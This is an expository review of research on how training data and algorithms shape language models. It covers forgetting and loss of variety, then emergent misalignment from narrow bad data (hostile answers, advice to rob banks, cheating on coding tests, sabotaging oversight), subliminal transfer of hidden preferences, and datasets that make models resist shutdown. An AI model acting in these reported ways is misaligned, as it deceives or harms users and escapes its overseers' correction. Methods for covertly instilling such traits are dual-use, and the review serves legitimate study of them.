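Training a model on one task can damage its other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The choice of algorithm makes a large difference to how much is lost. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with SFT, using answers from a larger Llama model, and with two kinds of RL. The table shows how many points an 8-billion-weight Llama model gained on the task it trained on, and how many it lost on average on other tasks, including mathematics and safety (a negative loss is an improvement).

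| Training task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss | REINFORCE, gain | REINFORCE, loss | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues also tested conversation by having a judge compare the chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, none after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles. Someone using it as a chatbot would have noticed a change only after SFT. A lower learning rate made SFT less destructive, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

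#### Two explanations

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways that might protect a model from forgetting: it usually has a KL penalty, it weights answers by their advantage, and it trains on answers from the current model (on-policy data). When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty, GRPO forgot about as little as before, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't calculate an advantage by comparing answers within a group, also forgot little, though it learned much less about arithmetic. These results leave on-policy data as the remaining explanation.

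They then tried to give SFT the same protection against forgetting. The model still forgot a lot when trained on correct answers that the starting model had written. But SFT caused little or no forgetting when they generated a new set of answers at the start of every pass through the problems. This takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step, as RL does.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also credit on-policy data and offer a theory of why it helps. A task usually has many good solutions, and they argue that RL tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their old proportions, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL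 divergence from the old model to this new one is 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If an SFT dataset contained only the second correct answer, a model that imitated it perfectly would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested this on a small network trained to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the old and new networks on the digit task predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whether the training was RL or SFT. For language models the R² was 0.71.

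In the digit task, it is also possible to calculate which set of correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. RL is therefore not essential for limiting forgetting if such labels can be found, but finding them for a language model is hard.

Chen and colleagues doubt that distance from the starting model explains so much of the forgetting. Across their runs, the correlation between the two was only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). A small Llama model trained on a teacher's answers moved further than one trained on its own answers but forgot less. They estimated each distance from only 100 examples, so measurement error may have weakened the correlation. Still, the theory is less reliable for language models than for digits.

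Their failed attempt to protect SFT is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The theory recommends imitating the always-correct model closest to the starting model, and the starting model's own correct answers are a sample from that closest model. Yet SFT on these answers ended far from the starting point, at a divergence of 39 for the small Llama model on general knowledge, compared with 4 for GRPO. Repeated training on a limited sample can apparently move a model well past the distribution the sample came from. If so, the distance may matter as Shenfeld and colleagues believe, but it depends on how the model is trained as well as on the answers it is trained on.

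On-policy training does not always reduce forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran a simulation that represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks of a curve. The RL-like method also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model could do. When the simulated model had only one peak to move, the SFT-like method forgot slightly less than the RL-like one. Chen and colleagues think real language models resemble the two-peak version.

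#### Whether on-policy data is data

If on-policy data explains most of the difference in forgetting, it matters whether we count it as data or as part of the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method in which the current model answers questions and is then trained on its correct answers with the same loss as SFT. This preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. They also used SimPO to train a model on a fixed dataset of correct and wrong answers, and that model forgot about as much as one trained with ordinary SFT. Someone who defines the algorithm as the loss function would have to attribute the difference in forgetting to the data.

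Data produced by RL keeps most of its benefit when it is saved and used in another training run. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers from a model that had already been through RL, and it learned and forgot about as much as the RL model had. Chen and colleagues similarly trained a model on answers saved during a GRPO run, and found slightly lower gains and slightly more forgetting than with GRPO itself.

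But making that file required running the algorithm, including its rule for when to generate new answers. The forgetting experiments therefore show the effect of an algorithmic choice that works by changing the data. To prevent forgetting, a developer can either change the algorithm to generate new answers more often or change the data by obtaining a file of answers close to the model's own.

Fresh answers seem to help a model keep its old abilities more than they help it learn a new task. In Chaudhry's experiment, three rounds of fresh answers recovered less than a third of GRPO's advantage on the new task. In the table above, REINFORCE and GRPO both used fresh answers and left the model's other abilities intact after training on the arithmetic puzzles, but GRPO gained 60 points on the puzzles and REINFORCE gained only 7.5.

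### Loss of variety

A chatbot can keep all its abilities and still become repetitive. If it is asked for a story many times, it may reuse the same names and settings. Researchers call this mode collapse. It is repetition within a single model's answers, which is separate from how much different companies' models resemble one another.

The evidence so far points to the later stages of training as the source of lost variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In that work, after post-training, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Such uniformity may be good for factual questions, but it is usually a fault in stories. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start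 out more varied than the target text and others less, and that SFT can bring both closer to the target's level of variety.

#### The best policy under a KL penalty

The objective that PPO maximises has an exact solution, which shows how variety can disappear. For a single prompt, we can write the objective as sums over the possible answers $y$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

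Here $\pi$ stands for the new model's probabilities. Now define another distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

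$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher than the second. The best policy multiplies the ratio between them, which was 1.5, by $\exp(0.1/\beta)$:

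| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

Under the loss that developers use to train reward models, a small reward gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the first answer in 52.5% of comparisons. SFT on the preferred answers from those comparisons would push the model towards giving the first answer 52.5% of the time. PPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would push it towards 80%. Pan and colleagues note that DPO has the same best policy as PPO when raters' choices follow the assumed formula, so DPO would also push the model towards 80%. With the same ratings, the algorithm determines how much variety is left in the model's answers.

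*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The second answer in the last row of the table also has a probability above zero, but it would appear only about once in 33,000 tries, too rarely for users to notice.

These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion and could set each answer's probability separately. Real training usually stops earlier, and changing one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

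#### Raters or the objective

In October 2025, two groups of researchers published rival explanations for the loss of variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to the data. They found that people who rate answers systematically favour familiar text, even when the answers are equally correct. They call this typicality bias and connect it with findings from cognitive psychology. Because of this bias, a reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would still score conventional answers higher.

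GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the loss of variety in a model's answers to the training objective. They argue that a model that loses variety may have been optimized correctly, because the best policy under that objective is concentrated on few answers. They show that the best policy tends to be this concentrated under common conditions, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers.

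The formula for the best policy allows both explanations to be right. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus for familiarity equal to $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of their taste. With the bonus as the reward, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With an $\alpha$ of about 0.25, the more familiar of the two answers above gets a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The raters' taste for familiar answers then accounts for the whole table, without any difference in quality. If the raters had no such taste, the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for any $\beta$, and even with it they would stay almost the same at a $\beta$ of 1. The result depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ comes from the ratings and $\beta$ from the algorithm. The raters' taste and a small $\beta$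 therefore interact, and neither would change the probabilities much in this example without the other.

Each explanation also covers cases that the other does not. When a program checks the answers, raters' tastes play no part, but the objective still does not reward spreading probability evenly. If a model finds one correct solution nine times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio. Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the standard of comparison. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with variety that post-training removes, and here it removes none. MARA, the remedy GX-Chen and colleagues propose, aims to cover all high-reward answers equally, and a nine-to-one ratio fails that standard.

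Without a KL penalty, even a tiny difference in reward makes the best policy drop every answer but one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising average reward, which it says the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, so that the answers' probabilities become proportional to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would then have probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47.

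Data can also narrow a model's output without raters or RL. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model that imitates those stories faithfully will repeat them, and a larger $\beta$ would not remove the habit if the reference model had already learned it.

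Zhang and colleagues propose recovering lost variety without retraining by asking the chatbot for several answers together with their probabilities, for instance five jokes about coffee. The evidence for this method is mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original version of the prompt with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 78% of the possibilities with Zhang's prompt and 93% with the plain one, while a small Llama model had covered 89% and 92%. Even if a prompt recovers lost variety, that would not show what had suppressed it, because both explanations allow the rarer answers to remain in the model.

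A crossed experiment could measure the two causes directly. Researchers would train copies of one model on either ordinary ratings or ratings adjusted to remove the bonus for familiar text, using several values of $\beta$ for each. If the formula is a good guide, adjusting the ratings should restore the most variety when $\beta$ is small and make little difference when $\beta$ is large.

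## Experiments that keep the algorithm and change a small part of the data

Researchers can also keep the algorithm the same and replace a few hundred or a few thousand training examples. Since 2025, several experiments have found that a small, narrow change of this kind can have broad effects. Models that learned one kind of bad answer began to behave badly on subjects that did not appear in the new examples.

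### From insecure code to hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

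Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers in any one subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

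Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four smaller models with published weights. They fine-tuned each one on 5,400 examples of either sound or subtly harmful advice, then drew 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions and had another model judge them. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on harmful advice:

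| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

After sound advice on the same subjects, no model exceeded 0.42%.

At least one part of the algorithm, the learning schedule, seems to matter little here. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing it had no meaningful effect, and that misalignment mostly grew as the loss on the bad advice fell. Wang and colleagues also used just 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

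Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce the same shift. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to bad answers about code, health, law or cars. The model became misaligned in many of the experiments, although nobody gave it bad answers to copy. A version without safety training shifted further than the ordinary one, whereas safety training had made little difference to how far GPT-4o shifted under SFT. The researchers suspect that the starting model matters more in RL because it produces its own training examples. Reflection AI's equation for the growth of a behaviour implies the same.

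Wang and colleagues changed the grader's instructions to get this result, so the change is on the border between data and algorithm. Their evidence from more realistic training is weaker. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In 2025, however, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported emergent misalignment after models learned to cheat during the kind of RL that developers use for their products. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this result alongside the experiments on bad advice.

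### The same answers to a different request

Betley and colleagues ran a control in which the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for an innocent reason, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model was much less misaligned than the one in the main experiment. The effect of flawed code on a model's character therefore depends on what the user asked for.

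In October 2025, two groups turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both habits from these examples. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

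They then tried to stop three datasets from causing emergent misalignment. The datasets contained insecure code, solutions that cheat on a task, and expressions of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, while the model still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code had no such effect, so the result depends on what the added sentence means.

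Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that all cheated by passing the one visible test but failing in general. They tried adding four different instructions to cheat to the training prompts. With two of them, the model solved more problems properly than before training, presumably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The technique also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

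Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time and training raises that to 95%. The log-odds of insecure code rise by about 7.5. If the inoculation, an instruction to write insecure code, has already raised the rate to 90%, the remaining rise is only about 0.75.

Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four cases, the more strongly an instruction brought out a behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in the Qwen experiment, several instructions worked well even though none had brought out any cheating before training. They may have made cheating only slightly more likely, too little for any to appear, but the researchers did not test this.

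Some system prompts can still bring out the misalignment after inoculation, and small differences in the wording of the instruction matter. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery by telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct, but the instruction worked much less well when they replaced "behave" with "respond". Both groups tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning.

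### Personas and similar examples

One explanation for these results treats training data as evidence about what kind of speaker the assistant is. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Fine-tuning then makes some of these personas more likely than others as the assistant's voice. In 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah published a version of this idea as the persona selection model. One can express it as a change in odds:

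$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}\,\prod_i \frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{malicious})}{P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{helpful})}$$

Here $x_i$ is a request and $y_i$ is the answer. Suppose the odds of a malicious speaker start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious speaker is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure program. After ten examples, the odds are 1,024 to 1,000. If the user needs insecure code for a class, a helpful speaker would write it too, so each factor is close to 1 and the odds barely change. An instruction to be evil has the same effect, because it explains the bad answer. The formula is only an analogy, since training does not carry out this calculation and the experiments above used thousands of examples.

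Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable themes. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the models trained by RL. In Gemma 3, Vetter and colleagues found a feature that activates on requests to switch to an "evil" mode. Strengthening it produced 62% misaligned answers, more than any of their fine-tuning runs. Strengthening randomly chosen features in the other three models produced an average of 0.2% or less.

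In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose the simpler explanation that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, in which a model gives bad answers to questions that resemble those it learned to answer badly. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training questions and on 822 test questions. The further the activity for a test question was from the training average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure comes from the layer of each network with the strongest correlation. The researchers also averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions, so the answer to a single question is harder to predict.

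They also rewrote training examples in a different format but kept the content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation and its bad answer into a request to complete a computer program and a program that embodied the same bad advice. The programming versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The advice versions were more similar to the test questions, which were ordinary conversation.

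Li and colleagues argue that a general evil persona would not fade with distance in this way. When they tested this by telling four models to act evil, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.08. But that average includes +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's correlation after emergent misalignment was almost the same, at −0.65. In Olmo, at least, this correlation cannot be used to distinguish an evil persona from generalization.

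The two explanations may also describe the same process at different levels. A model's internal activity reflects who seems to be speaking as well as the subject and format, so questions that produce similar activity may be ones the model would answer in the same voice. A persona can also depend on context, just as a person may be rude only at work.

Another result fits both explanations. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their misalignment features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. The questions and answers may have had more effect because they look more like a chatbot's conversations, or because they are evidence about how the assistant speaks, whereas a villain's speech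 is mainly evidence about the villain. Something in the machine-written phrasing could also explain the difference.

### Reactions written from a single belief

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested a shift in character that involved no bad advice or malice. The experiment was based on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. According to this model, people's beliefs about themselves shape how they react to events, explain them and cope with them. The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, as someone holding each of six beliefs. Three were negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites.

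The researchers trained each of ten models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights, separately on each set of about 343 reactions. The situations, questions and training settings were the same for every belief, so only the replies differed. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. They analysed only kinds of question absent from the training data, such as what the speaker would do next or why something had happened. Across the ten models, the share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations did not produce this shift.

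The trained belief also affected factual answers. In three of the models, the researchers compared versions trained on reactions that reflected a belief of being incapable with versions trained on reactions that reflected the opposite belief. Both versions gave about the same number of correct answers when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was, the version trained to believe it was incapable chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often, even on questions that both had answered correctly, so a user might conclude that it knew less. This shift differed from emergent misalignment, because at most 0.1% of the models' answers to Betley's questions were misaligned.

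To see whether it mattered whose reactions these were, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in other ways. In one Llama model, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. The persona account predicts this order, since the model's own replies are the best evidence about the assistant. But the worksheet still produced about half the shift, and training also changed the models' judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training data.

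Similarity of wording explained little of the shift, with an R² of 0.065 in the same Llama model. This does not rule out the explanation Li and colleagues favour, because they measured similarity inside the model being trained. The questionnaire is also a limited measure of behaviour, because the models wrote nothing and the researchers took the most probable of the six replies as the model's choice.

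### Stories about AI in the pretraining corpus

Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI, so text about AI could matter a great deal if a chatbot's character depends on what the model has learned about the speaker it is supposed to be. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on an ordinary web corpus, and another on the same corpus with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents about AI systems in tempting situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems behaved well in the documents given to one of these models and badly in those given to the other.

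The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios in which an AI must choose between two actions. One asks whether an AI that is designing its successor should make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents dealt with scenarios like those in the article-based questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook-based questions. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

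| Pretraining corpus | Article-based questions | Textbook-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it extended to questions that matched none of the training documents. The bad stories raised the rate only on the questions they were written for.

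Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same SFT and DPO, which pretraining studies of skills and stereotypes rarely do. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good stories chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article-based questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. This 25-point difference is about two thirds of the 36-point difference before post-training, although the added instruction makes the comparison rough.

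The bad stories had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in post-training, but the result could also be due to chance, since they had the resources for only one run per corpus. Some models given the bad stories later in training did remain more misaligned after post-training.

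The stories made up only 1% of the corpus but amounted to about 5.5 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion for all of SFT. A much smaller amount may work nearly as well, because adding 500 million tokens of good stories at the end of base training led to a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when good stories were included throughout.

The good stories did not protect a model against emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained it on narrowly bad data. This seems to count against the persona account, because a firmly established good persona should be harder to change. In the formula, however, thousands of examples would outweigh almost any starting odds. The post-training also lacked the large-scale RL that commercial chatbots receive, so it is a limited test of what survives post-training.

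### Preferences carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which a person cannot see what is wrong with the new data by reading it, unlike in the experiments above. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything except numbers from its output. A student model trained on the lists came to prefer the same animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning. It is a purer version of the effect Liu and colleagues saw when student models picked up their teachers' leanings from tasks without opinion questions.

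Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, and they proposed a mathematical explanation that relies on a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement with small Pythia models. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
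|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start makes it far larger. The medians leave out students that did not beat every control, so the true difference is even larger.

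This is an interaction between data and model. The same kind of file can strongly change one student and hardly affect another, so its influence has no size until someone names the student. Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from different points in pretraining. They could describe nearly all the variation in transfer, $T_{ij}$, as a product:

$$T_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Here $a_i$ measures how well teacher $i$ passes on a preference, and $b_j$ measures how readily student $j$ picks one up. With a correction for how close the teacher and student were in training, this formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia results. If two students have factors of 1 and 5, replacing a teacher whose factor is 1 with one whose factor is 4 adds 3 points for the first student and 15 for the second.

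The fine-tuning method matters as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many new weights it trains. With one Qwen model, a preference for wolves appeared in 21% of answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before training. The system prompt had a larger effect. At rank 8, the rate was 98% when the prompt named the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, but fell to 1% when the researchers tested the same model with the usual Qwen prompt.

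Nief and colleagues called the effect an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later found it when training all the weights, though their model had only 160 million. Either way, the algorithm's settings help determine whether a model picks up a preference from the numbers.

The effect of the data may depend less on the starting model in on-policy distillation, which the developers of Beam and Solar Open 2 used. Tang and colleagues found that transfer with this method was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Screening the text could not remove the preference, because the student wrote the text and the preference came through the teacher's probabilities. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly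 reduced the transfer in small Pythia models.

### Searching for data with side effects

Until recently, researchers found such cases by accident or built them by hand. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Their programs generated, rewrote or selected sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each set, and kept the sets that made a behaviour more common. This produced 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repeated apologies.

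Although the search used a single small model, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models tested. In most cases, then, the effect depends more on the data than on the particular model, unlike the effect of a preference hidden in numbers. The share was lower, at 53%, among datasets whose effects AI judges could not predict.

People are poor at predicting these side effects. In a test with 21 machine-learning researchers, 63% of their guesses named a behaviour that the dataset really caused, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best AI model scored 86%. However, about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. Ye and colleagues think this effect is so common because fine-tuning makes the model engage with questions about shutdown that it used to answer with a standard disclaimer.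 Many of the side effects are modest, and some did not reappear in repeat training runs.

The search programs discarded datasets without the wanted effect, and Betley, Wang and Vetter also chose data that they had reason to think would be harmful. These experiments show that a small dataset can have a large effect, but not how often the datasets developers actually use have one. They also cannot be used to compare data with algorithms, because the algorithm hardly varied.

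In the results from Vetter and colleagues, the share of variance explained by data depends on which datasets are compared. Across all 24 of their fine-tuned models, whether the training advice was sound or harmful accounts for about 93% of the variance in misalignment. Among the 12 models trained on harmful advice, the data differ only in subject, which accounts for about 18% of the variance, while the base model accounts for 42% and a mixture of interaction and chance for the rest. Commercial developers all try to train on sound advice, so the difference behind the 93% figure hardly exists among deployed chatbots.

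## Statistical comparisons of released models

Comparing released models avoids the artificial datasets of many fine-tuning experiments, and it can include models far larger than an academic group could train. But outsiders see only the combinations of data and algorithm that somebody chose to build. Suppose only two of the four chatbots in the first invented table exist. One learned from dataset A with algorithm 1 and gives 20% supportive answers, and the other learned from dataset B with algorithm 2 and gives 70%. In the table, the dataset contributes 40 of the 50 points between them, but the two results would be the same if the dataset contributed 10 points and the algorithm 40.

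A statistical comparison of many models can separate the influence of training data from that of learning algorithms if some companies combine the two differently. It can't correct for differences that nobody has recorded, and many companies keep their corpora and training settings secret.

### Predicting test scores

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected published details of 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion weights. For architecture, they recorded features such as the number of layers, the positional encoding (how the network keeps track of word order) and the type of layer normalization (how it keeps its internal values in a stable range). For data, they recorded the number of tokens, the share in English, and the shares of web pages, code, books, academic writing and reference works. Many developers don't publish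 these shares, so the researchers also estimated them by having each model write thousands of texts without a prompt and sorting the texts by type. For models with a published share of web text, the estimated and published shares had a correlation of 0.92.

The researchers then fitted a program to predict test scores, first from size and token count alone and then with the most useful other features added. The table shows its average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fitting:

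| Test | Always guessing the median | Size and token count | With other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (Lambada) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The other features reduced the error by 3% to 28% across all the tests. Size and token count accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, especially on exam questions. Token count is itself a property of the data, so this result does not imply that data is unimportant.

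The improvement may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the extra features by checking which ones lowered the prediction error, apparently on the same 92 models. Models from one family also tend to share a corpus, so a feature such as the proportion of code could partly indicate which family a model belongs to.

The share of code was one of the most useful features. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code did better at programming but worse on language tests, and 15% to 25% seemed to give the best balance. To test this correlation experimentally, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues did short training runs of small models on mixtures with different amounts of code. The results largely agreed, with about 8% best for language alone and 15% to 25% best for language and programming together.

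Among the architectural choices unrelated to size, only the type of layer normalization and the positional encoding mattered noticeably, and only on some tests. After a correction for the tendency to publish favourable results, the now-standard versions of both were associated with gains of roughly two percentage points. This fits the controlled pretraining grid, in which the corpus also mattered more than the model recipe. But the 92 models were all similar transformers, and the data included little about optimizers, so the analysis had little chance of detecting an effect of the algorithm.

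### The developer as a factor

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and treated the developer as a factor in its own right. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

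Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is the computation used to train it. $\delta_t$ stands for the release period, $\nu_j$ for the developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ for the remainder. Computation explained 32% of the variation across all the models. Depending on which models were included, the developer explained 14% to 34%, the release period explained 3% to 10%, and 32% to 47% was unexplained.

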